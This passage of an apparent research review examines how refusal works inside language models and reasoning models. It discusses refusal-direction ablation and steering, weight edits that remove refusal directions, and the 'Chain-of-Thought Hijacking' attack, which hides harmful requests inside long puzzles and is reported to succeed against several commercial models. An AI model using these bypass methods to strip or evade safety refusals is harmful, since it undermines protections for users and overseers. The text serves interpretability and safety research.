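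Random directions test whether any push of the same size would restore refusal. Kwon tried 24 of them, all perpendicular to the harm direction and of equal length. They restored refusal in 14% of cases on average, so part of the harm direction's 48% is not specific to harm. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a researcher who tried only one could have reached almost any conclusion. The 48% was measured on 100 requests and has a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 58%.

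Kwon replaced the model's entire activation at the start of the answer with the average from harmful requests, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. But the control, which used the average from harmless requests, also restored refusal in 100% of cases. Overwriting the activation was enough to stop the model from complying, whatever the new content was.

Other methods need random controls that match what they change. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers refusal by rotating activations within a plane, and as a control it replaces one or both of the plane's axes with random directions. With one random axis, refusal became noticeably harder to steer in most models, but Qwen2.5 7B remained easy to steer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that removing six selected attention heads weakened the refusal component more than removing six random ones.

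The last control is a check on general ability. When Kwon removed all the attention heads in the model's first layer, the answers contained no refusals, but they were gibberish, so the absence of refusals didn't show that the model was complying. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting an intervention as successful only if the answer is coherent. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) removed at most 3% of the relevant heads when it had reasoning models generate full answers, because removing many more can make the text collapse.

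When researchers add a signal to restore refusal under load, they should test whether the model still writes coherent text and whether it can still answer questions about the long document or solve the second task. If the signal prevents the model from using the document, refusal may return because the load is gone rather than because the safety mechanism was repaired.

### Backup components can hide a head's role

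Removing an attention head may not show how much refusal depends on it, because the rest of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for individual heads on ordinary text. For example, a head might directly add 0.5 to a model's score for the correct next word, but removing it might lower the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3.

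This compensation is partial and erratic. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from a routine step that rescales the residual stream before the model uses it. Removing one contribution tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. The size of this effect depends on whether researchers replace the head's output with zeros, its average, or its output on other text, so a thorough test should try more than one replacement.

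In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that disabling selected attention heads barely affected refusal. They ranked the heads of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by how strongly each attends to the system prompt while the model writes its answer. They then set the output of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 heads to zero and gave each model 50 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused 39, 49 and 50 of them. At most one refusal per model turned into compliance, even with 20 heads disabled, and disabling 20 other heads at random changed nothing. However, shifting attention within the layers that contain the top-ranked heads did change whether two of the three models refused.

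Srivastava and Panda conclude that the rest of the network compensates for a missing head but can't detect that a working head is attending to the wrong text. They did not measure the compensation, and a simpler explanation for the null result is that a head that attends strongly to the system prompt may contribute little to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output points along the refusal direction, and reports that masking a small number of the top-ranked heads does bypass refusal. Srivastava and Panda also tested only replacement with zeros and judged the answers by keywords.

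Removing attention heads may be the wrong way to test the effect of load, because the heads keep running during a long prompt but may attend to something other than the request. A closer test would be to keep the long prompt, restore the heads' attention to the request, and see whether the model refuses again.

If researchers erase the direction at one layer, later layers can also write it back, which is a good reason to ablate at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did. Refusal doesn't necessarily depend on the layer that yields the most effective direction. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing each layer's own version of the direction suppresses refusal just as well when that layer is left alone. A weak signal at one layer under load is therefore poor evidence that the whole model has lost it, so the component has to be measured at several layers.

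### The last token may be the wrong place to look

Most studies measure the refusal component at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested whether it has its strongest effect there. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a key word, which made one of them harmful. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model's run on the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

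Across 40 pairs, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, then faded and recovered only partly at the end of the prompt. On a larger set of 160 pairs, copying the token after the harmful word made Llama-3.2 3B refuse more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. The difference disappeared when the team copied six tokens at once. They attribute this to the prompts being so short that the last six tokens often included the ones just after the harmful word.

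A loaded prompt can put thousands of tokens between the harmful words and the end of the prompt. Measuring the component at both positions would show where the signal gets lost. If the component is at its usual strength just after the harmful words but weak at the end, the model has detected the harm but failed to carry that signal forward. If it is weak at both, the problem starts earlier. Hu and colleagues say their evidence shows only sufficiency.

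Position also matters when adding a signal. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of the answer and restored 42% of refusals with the first half alone, about as many as with the whole answer (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, so a repair may fail because it was applied too late in the answer. In reasoning models, researchers can either keep the original chain of thought while they intervene or let the model write it again with the intervention in place, and the two can give very different results.

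### Judges can mistake refusals for compliance

All of these measurements depend on counting refusals correctly. The method that needs the least computation searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that". In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a safety classifier, which is itself a language model, on 50 answers they had labelled by hand.

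| Judge | Refusals identified | Compliant answers identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Model judge | 84% | 88% | 86% |

Phrase matching caught 36% of the refusals, and each one it missed counts as compliance. Judging from the overall scores, half of the answers were refusals, so the 36% is based on only 25 cases. Yang and colleagues found that matching stock phrases is less reliable for reasoning models.

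If a judge's errors were the same in every condition, they would mostly make real effects look smaller. Errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous, and load can cause them by changing how a model words its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both with and without load, but phrase matching catches 95% of its short, formulaic refusals and only 36% of the longer ones it writes under load. The measured refusal rate would fall from about 86% to 32%, nearly the same drop as in the invented example, even though the model refused just as often. To guard against this, researchers need to label a sample of answers by hand in each condition, including those with an intervention, and record incoherent answers separately from both refusal and compliance.

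## Does long reasoning weaken the refusal signal?

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, by Zhao, Fu and colleagues, is the main attempt to explain refusal failures after long reasoning in terms of what happens inside a model. They argue that harmful words raise the refusal component and harmless words lower it, so the component shrinks as a harmless chain of thought takes up more of the model's attention. The model complies once the component is too small to trigger a refusal. They call this refusal dilution.

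If this is right, long reasoning should raise compliance, lower the refusal component and draw attention away from the harmful words. Putting the signal back should restore refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested the first three predictions but not the last.

### Compliance at different lengths of reasoning

A pilot experiment used s1-32B, an open reasoning model whose chain of thought is easy to cut short or extend. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when a short placeholder replaced its reasoning, 51% when it reasoned for as long as it normally would, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to work at length, step by step.

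These differences are large, but the extended condition involved an instruction to make a thorough attempt at the task as well as more reasoning, and that instruction could push a model towards compliance by itself. Dilution is also an odd explanation for this result, because the model was reasoning about the harmful request, so its chain of thought was likely to repeat the request's harmful words.

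*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell almost steadily as the limit on the chain of thought dropped from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and it was lowest with reasoning switched off. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are embedded in jailbreak prompts, the rate stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and fell sharply only below that. Dilution would predict a larger change across that thirtyfold range, unless compliance was already close to its ceiling.

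*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes an attack of the same name that embeds a harmful request in a long, harmless puzzle, so that most of the model's reasoning is about the puzzle. On 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Three earlier attacks on reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 69% of the time on the same requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. Zhao and colleagues also refined the prompts based on the target's responses, so the rates measure how well an optimised attack works rather than the effect of a given amount of reasoning on refusal.

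### The refusal direction in Qwen3-14B

The team switched to Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers, so they could examine a model's internals. They extracted a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and the strongest candidate came from layer 25, at the fourth token from the end of the prompt. Ablating this direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94% to 1%.

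The second result relies on phrase matching, which Yang and colleagues found unreliable for reasoning models. But all its errors in their test were missed refusals, which would make compliance look higher than it was. The 1% figure is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of phrase matching.

Zhao and colleagues showed with these two interventions that the direction causally affects refusal in a reasoning model, at least on ordinary requests. They did not repeat either intervention after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so their results don't show whether the direction still controls refusal at that point or whether the model responds to it less.

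### The component over 47,000 tokens

They measured the strength of the refusal signal at different reasoning lengths. They gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by an instruction, and it generated a chain of thought with about 47,000 tokens on the puzzle, followed by reasoning about the instruction. They kept the puzzle-solving part and discarded the rest, including the answer. They then cut tokens from the middle to make shorter versions of roughly 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens, ran the model on each version, and measured the refusal component at the last token.

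The instructions were harmless, harmful, or harmful and placed inside a well-known role-play jailbreak. For both harmful kinds, the component in the later layers fell as the reasoning grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the same trend less clearly, over a narrower range of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Because the cuts were made from the middle, every version of a chain ends with the same words. The fall in the signal therefore can't come from different text at the point of measurement, a problem that distorted some of Kwon's readings. But the cuts leave an abrupt break in every version except the longest, and a model might process broken text differently. The paper also plots all three kinds of instruction without giving a number for the gap between harmful and harmless ones, so it is hard to tell how much less useful the signal became.

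A bigger problem is where the measurement falls. The last token of the puzzle-solving comes before the model has turned to the instruction, and well before it begins to answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give a reason to expect a weak signal at such a point even in a model that goes on to refuse. They took chains of thought from open reasoning models and sorted them by whether the final answer was a refusal. At each point t in the chain, they measured how far apart the two groups' activations were in the last layer:

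J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of the chains that end in refusal and in compliance, and V is the variance within the two groups. J was high at the first token of the chain, dropped through the middle and rose again towards the end. The model's eventual choice was therefore easier to read from its activations at the start and end of the chain than in the middle.

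The result from Ri and colleagues doesn't contradict the fall in the refusal component, because J isn't a projection onto the refusal direction and the chains they studied weren't long stretches of puzzle-solving. But their result does mean that a low component partway through the reasoning is weak evidence of a low component when the answer begins.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the component in successful and failed attacks, but they measured it at the last token of the finished answer. By then the model has written either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the component may just reflect which one it wrote. The clearest evidence that longer reasoning lowers the component therefore comes from Qwen3-14B, while the clearest evidence that it raises compliance comes from a different model, s1-32B. Refusal rates for Qwen3-14B at each of the six lengths would have shown whether compliance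 rises as the component falls in the same model.

### The attention ratio

Dilution is a claim about attention, so the team also measured how attention heads divided their weight between the harmful words and the puzzle. They defined the attention ratio as

attention ratio = (total attention to the harmful tokens in the prompt) / (total attention to the puzzle tokens in the prompt)

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a relative decline of about 17%. The decline was largest in layers 15 to 35. Memory limits prevented tests of longer reasoning, so the measurement covers less than a tenth of the range over which the refusal component was tracked.

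Both terms of the ratio refer to the prompt, not the reasoning text. Suppose a head gives the puzzle 40% of its attention and the harmful words 8%, a ratio of 0.2. If new reasoning text then takes half of the head's attention, drawn proportionally from everything else, the shares fall to 20% and 4%. The ratio is still 0.2 even though the harmful words have lost half their influence.

The attention ratio therefore can't detect simple dilution. It must have fallen because the model attended less to the harmful words relative to the puzzle. That isn't surprising if the model was solving the puzzle at the time, because solving it requires the clues. On this reading, the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

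The team's attention maps for ten jailbreak samples come closer to testing dilution itself. As Qwen3-14B began the harmful part of its answer, most of its attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the harmful instruction. But harmless reasoning also made up most of the text, and the maps include no refusals for comparison. A model that refuses after long reasoning might divide its attention similarly.

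### Sixty attention heads

Zhao and colleagues report in the paper's abstract that ablating selected attention heads "causally decrease[s] refusal". To choose the heads, they calculated how strongly the attention ratio of each head in layers 15 to 35 was associated with reasoning length, then selected the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew.

They then ablated six of these heads at a time, which weakened the refusal component more than ablating six random heads did. Ablating six selected heads from layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than ablating six from the deeper layers. The team takes this as a sign that dilution begins before the model settles on a refusal. Another possible explanation is that an earlier change passes through more layers, so its effect can grow more.

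These experiments measured the refusal component, not whether the model refused. The component could shrink noticeably and still be large enough to produce a refusal. Srivastava and Panda found that disabling attention heads barely affected refusal, so whether a smaller component reduces refusals needs its own test. Random controls can also vary widely, as Kwon found with random directions, so a convincing comparison would use many random sets of six heads.

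The experiment supports the narrower claim that these heads help carry information about harm to the place where the component was read. It doesn't show that long reasoning lowers refusal by weakening these heads. Showing that would take a rescue test, which restores the lost signal after long reasoning and checks whether refusal returns. The team reports no such test, so the shrinking component could cause compliance or merely accompany it.

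### Evidence that more reasoning helps

Nine months before *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, a team at OpenAI reported nearly the opposite in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The team varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning while under attack. The models had not been specially trained against the attacks or given any information about them.

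The clearest gains came on tasks with one clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular answer, such as 42. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The rule to ignore the block was stated in the prompt, as Mittal's formatting instructions were, so these results may not carry over to refusal that comes from safety training.

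Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But an automated attacker that could keep rewording the request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to rewordings so mild that answering them no longer broke OpenAI's policies, even though the grader still counted the answers as harmful.

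They also had 40 people try to break o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts per level. The team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested level of reasoning | Average attempts per successful attack | Share of prompts from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% |
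| 4 | 15.9 | 20% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% |
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% |

The first column of results is the more convincing one. Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. In the second comparison, some of the difference may come from the prompts, because all those tried at level 1 had already succeeded at a higher level, while all those tried at level 5 had succeeded only at lower ones.

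Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They set the length of the chain of thought at between 100 and 16,000 tokens, cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. Longer reasoning helped models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. But longer reasoning hardly affected refusal of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

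That flat line is hard to reconcile with a general rule that long reasoning weakens refusal, and it conflicts with the pilot on s1-32B. The two experiments used different models, requests and judges. The pilot's extended condition also asked for greater effort on the task, which Wu and colleagues didn't do.

The picture changed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought itself instead of the final answer. Safety on harmful requests then fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew. They point out that some decline is almost inevitable. If each token has at least a small probability p of introducing harmful content, the probability that a chain of L tokens contains some is at least

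1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this comes to about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The risk per token is the same, so a longer chain can contain more harmful text even if the refusal signal does not weaken. Studies that judge the reasoning therefore measure something different from studies that judge the answer.

Ri and colleagues compared models' answers to harmful and benign requests with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of request, got the same majority outcome either way. Where outcomes changed, three of the four models became more compliant with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning changed how cautious the models were overall, but didn't make any of them better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Forcing a model to reason beyond its natural stopping point made little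 difference, because the outcome rarely changed after about the first fifth of its chain of thought.

One proposed reason for these disagreements is that reasoning helps some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and argues that it works best when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. This could explain the results for s1-32B, which had little robustness to begin with and complied with 27% of harmful requests even with almost no reasoning. It explains Claude 4 Sonnet less easily, because the three earlier attacks succeeded on that model only 5% to 22% of the time, yet it complied 94% of the time when the request came with a puzzle. The hypothesis can explain this result only if the puzzle prompts were less like the model's training data than the earlier attacks were.

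### The amount of reasoning and its subject

Extra reasoning may instead help when it is about the request and hurt when it is about something else. Zhao and colleagues provide a small test of this. They tried the puzzle attack on 50 harmful requests with GPT-5-mini set to three levels of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort.

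These rates represent 36, 38 and 34 successes out of 50 requests. Each has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points, so the settings can't be ranked. But we would expect clearly more compliance at high effort than at minimal effort if the model's own reasoning diluted the refusal signal, or clearly less if extra reasoning protected the model. Neither happened. The puzzle was in the prompt at every setting, and its presence seems to have mattered more than how long the model was allowed to think.

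There are two reasons for caution. The team didn't know whether the effort setting directly controls the length of the reasoning. A model on minimal effort may also work through the puzzle in its visible answer, in which case the harmful request would have come after a lot of harmless text at all three settings.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that more reasoning effort made answers much safer in a task where the model had to reason about the harm. They scattered parts of a harmful goal through a long document, so a model could discover the goal only by putting the parts together. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B on documents of about 16,000 tokens. An answer counted as safe unless it fully achieved the harmful goal.

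| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe answers | Harmful goal not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% |

In the larger GPT-OSS-120B, with documents of 64,000 tokens, safe answers rose from 12% to 40% and then 63% as reasoning effort increased. The last column of the table suggests that effort helped because the model recognized harmful goals more often. With little reasoning, it mostly assembled the goal without noticing that it was harmful. Fu and colleagues based this on reading the chains of thought, so they don't claim that better recognition is the only cause.

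Differences in what the model reasons about would explain several of the conflicting results. In Fu and colleagues' task, reasoning can reveal harm that a quick reading misses. When the prompt states a rule, as in many of the OpenAI tests, reasoning lets the model check its answer against the rule. An openly harmful request has no hidden harm to uncover, which would fit the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found. A puzzle takes a lot of reasoning, but none of it is relevant to safety.

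Zaremba and colleagues saw hints of the same problem. Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. They describe many of these long chains as unproductive loops and note that their automated attacker sometimes succeeded by getting the model to use its reasoning on unrelated tasks. This is only a correlation, and an unusually confusing attack could cause both long reasoning and compliance. But it does show how reasoning could help on average even if attacks succeed more often in the longest cases.

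The s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1 models complied more when they reasoned more, even though they were reasoning about the harmful request, so the subject of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in compliance. Yang and colleagues found that in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the chain of thought partly determines whether the model refuses or complies. Reasoning that leans towards helping could therefore produce compliance at any length.

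The length of the reasoning also differs greatly between the studies. The high-effort chains in Fu and colleagues' table average under 4,000 characters, or perhaps a thousand tokens, while the refusal component of Qwen3-14B was tracked over 47,000 tokens. Moderate reasoning about a request could improve refusal even if tens of thousands of tokens on another subject weaken it.

Researchers could separate the two factors using the trimmed chains of thought from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. They could have Qwen3-14B continue from each one, consider the instruction and answer, then count how often it refuses. If 1,000 tokens of puzzle-solving lowered refusal as much as 47,000 did, the distraction would be the cause and length would hardly matter. If refusal instead fell gradually with the component at the start of the answer, dilution would become much more plausible, and it would be worth adding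 the lost signal back to see whether refusal returned.

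## Does the refusal direction still control a model that reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model might decide whether to refuse before its chain of thought, during it or at the end. If the decision forms during the reasoning, a direction measured at the end of the prompt may control only part of that decision.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for this point in four open models. Three of them (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the output of a larger reasoning model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought.

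### How much depends on the chain of thought

The team collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For this test they added 500 more borderline ones, partly because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and then five answers per chain. A judge model, which saw the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance).

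The team compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among the five answers that followed each chain of thought. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers that share a chain would vary as much as answers that don't.

| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers to a prompt | Spread over answers to one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
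| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the spread in the DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B, but these averages overstate the effect. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 answers complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. Within four of the five chains it is 0, and within the fifth it is 0.40, so the average is 0.08, which is less than half of 0.20 even though the chain made no difference.

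Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. For some of them, every answer to certain chains complied and every answer to the others refused. Suppose five chains are each followed by five answers, and ten of the 25 answers comply. If the chain has no influence, the chance that those ten are all the answers from just two chains is about one in 330,000. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with nearly this pattern in each of the two models they examined further. The prompt and the weights were the same in every run, so only the sampled text of the reasoning could have caused the difference.

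To find out which part of the text mattered, the researchers cut the chains of thought after each sentence and let the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek Llama-8B, the outcome was mostly settled early, often by the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was settled more gradually. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead DeepSeek Llama-8B to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations. In the published examples, openings that described someone else asking for the information tended to lead to refusal, while openings that treated the question as the model's own tended to lead to compliance. The same sentences had similar effects in DeepSeek Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model.

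The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in all 25 runs, so the refusal component measured there is the same whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. On prompts like these, that measurement can at best predict how likely the model is to refuse. These prompts are a selected minority, however. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, gave nearly the same kind of answer to most prompts whichever chain of thought it wrote.

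### Ablating the direction in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested whether ablation works as it does in chat models. They computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from all the tokens in the chain of thought. To do this, they compared prompts or chains that consistently led to refusal with ones that consistently led to compliance, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. The two directions generally had a low cosine similarity, so the direction that separates refusal from compliance is generally different before and during the reasoning.

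They ablated each direction at every layer and token position while the models wrote new reasoning and new answers. The test prompts were 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | Average score after ablating the end-of-prompt direction | Average score after ablating the chain-of-thought direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
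| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both directions affected refusal in all four models, but less reliably than a single direction does in chat models. In a second test, on 487 prompts, the share that GPT-OSS-20B refused fell from 93.4% to 7.0% with the end-of-prompt direction and to 3.5% with the chain-of-thought direction. This seems to be stronger control, but a prompt counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, so it could stop counting as refused while more than half of its answers were still refusals.

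Ablation also damaged reasoning models more than chat models, whose average losses on standard tests were under 1%. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction typically lowered scores on benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of their original values. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B raised the share of chains of thought it failed to finish from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some of its reasoning turned into endless loops or gibberish.

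The 0.56 in the table is low because the model often failed to finish its reasoning, and the team scored unfinished chains as zero. Only about 60% of the chains finished, and nearly all of those led to compliance. For this model, ablation removed refusal but also some of the ability to reason.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In a chat model, ablating or steering the refusal direction affects the answer directly. In a reasoning model, it can also change the chain of thought, and that text then influences the answer. Yang and colleagues separated these two effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

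They used 100 harmful requests that the model refused without steering. To weaken refusal, they steered the model by subtracting a multiple of a refusal direction, extracted at the end of the prompt, from the activations at every token position. They tested steering with the original reasoning held fixed, with no reasoning, and with new reasoning that the model wrote while being steered. They also had the model answer from that new reasoning with steering switched off. The table shows how often the model complied.

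| Reasoning before the answer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| None | not reported | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | 48% | 94% |

The top row shows how steering affects the answer when the text of the reasoning is held fixed. Steering reversed 39% of the refusals. A direction extracted at the end of the chain of thought reversed a similar share, 43%, so the limited effect doesn't come from measuring the direction too early.

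The left column shows the effect of the text alone. Replacing the original reasoning with the version rewritten under steering produced 48% compliance even though the activations were no longer being steered, so the effect of steering persisted through the text.

Steering and rewritten reasoning have roughly additive effects, and neither accounts for most of the control by itself. Steering alone contributed 39 points and rewritten reasoning alone contributed 48, which sum to 87, while the two together produced 94%. With only 100 requests, the margin of error on the smaller figures is about ten points, so the results are consistent with simple addition.

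The condition without reasoning is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39% to 70% to mean that the original reasoning reinforces refusal and partly restores the refusal signal that steering weakened. But we don't know how often the model complies when it has neither reasoning nor steering. The researchers chose requests that the model refused after reasoning, and it might comply with some of them without reasoning, even without steering. Earlier tests on DeepSeek models suggest that it would comply with few of them, since attacks succeeded least often with reasoning switched off.

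They also did not measure the refusal component while the model answered, so "rebuilding the signal" is one of several possible mechanisms. When a chain of thought ends with a decision to decline, a refusal is the natural continuation of the text, which could keep the model refusing even if the component along the original direction stayed low.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence that the reasoning text affects refusal. It found that GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning can lead it into or out of a refusal, even though its decision draws on an internal signal of harm.

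### Why the ablation results disagree

Different groups have reported very different results for the same reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-14B to 91% by ablating one direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also ablated one direction in that model and reached 6%. For Qwen3-8B, Winninger reports 7%, while Yamaguchi and colleagues report an average score of 0.60. In GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues reached 0.56 with the end-of-prompt direction, while Reblitz-Richardson reversed only 4% of refusals.

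Part of the wider disagreement arises because experiments that keep the original chain of thought will show weak control, while those that let the model rewrite it can show strong control. But this difference can't explain the Qwen3-8B results, because the model wrote its own reasoning after the intervention in both experiments. It can't explain every result for DeepSeek Llama-8B either. Yang and colleagues reached 94%, while ablating an end-of-prompt direction gave an average score of only 0.29, even though the model rewrote its reasoning in both cases.

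The type of intervention may explain part of that last difference. Ablation sets the refusal component to zero, whereas subtracting a multiple of the direction can push it well below zero. A model may still refuse when the component is zero and comply only when it is clearly negative. The two teams also computed their directions from different prompts and token positions.

How researchers choose the direction also matters. Zhao and colleagues followed the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which tests candidate directions by their effect on refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked the layer where ablation produced the most compliance while the text stayed mostly coherent. Winninger, at least for the paper's new method, picked layers by how accurately a classifier could tell harmful from harmless activations. The layer where a classifier is most accurate may not be the one where ablation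 changes behaviour most, so Winninger's choice could make ablation look weaker.

Winninger's explanation is that refusal takes up several dimensions in larger models. The new method fits a flexible classifier to the activations and finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests after Winninger removed one or more directions from the weights. The second column of figures gives results for the older method, which is based on the difference between two averages.

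| Model | Unedited | One direction, older method | One direction, new method | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The evidence that refusal uses several dimensions is strongest in Qwen3-8B. Removing up to ten random directions left its refusal rate unchanged, and removing the five selected directions barely affected its score on a general knowledge test. But in Qwen3-1.7B, removing random directions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the large effect of removing the selected directions in that model isn't specific to refusal.

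The Qwen3-14B result is less reliable because the model's knowledge score fell after the edits, and Winninger could not explain why. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a blog post about similar experiments on the Qwen3 models, attributes a similar loss in the 14B model to editing its weights at lower numerical precision than those of the other models. A faulty edit might also explain why even five directions had so little effect, though nobody has checked this.

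The same post reports that ablating a single direction can fail completely in Llama 3.2 3B, which is not a reasoning model. Ablation may therefore have a weak effect in newer models as much because of how developers now train them to refuse as because of the chain of thought.

The way responses are scored is another source of disagreement. According to the post, Qwen3-8B may refuse at first and then provide harmful content more than 4,000 tokens later, so an experiment that stops the model early would record a refusal. Incoherent text can also be mistaken for compliance. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated a direction averaged over GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought, 88% of refusals disappeared, but only because the output had become incoherent. Ablating a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning removed no refusals.

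The refusal direction clearly has some influence in reasoning models, but together these results make it hard to defend the strong claim that one direction controls refusal there as it does in chat models. How much influence it has depends on whether the reasoning can change along with the activations, how the researchers found the direction, and whether they count broken text as compliance.

### The refusal cliff

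*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracked a refusal signal through the reasoning of unmodified models to see when it weakens. The researchers trained a probe on last-layer activations at the final token before the answer. They used harmful requests that the model had refused as examples of refusal, and harmless conversations as examples of non-refusal. The probe identified refusals with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. The researchers then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

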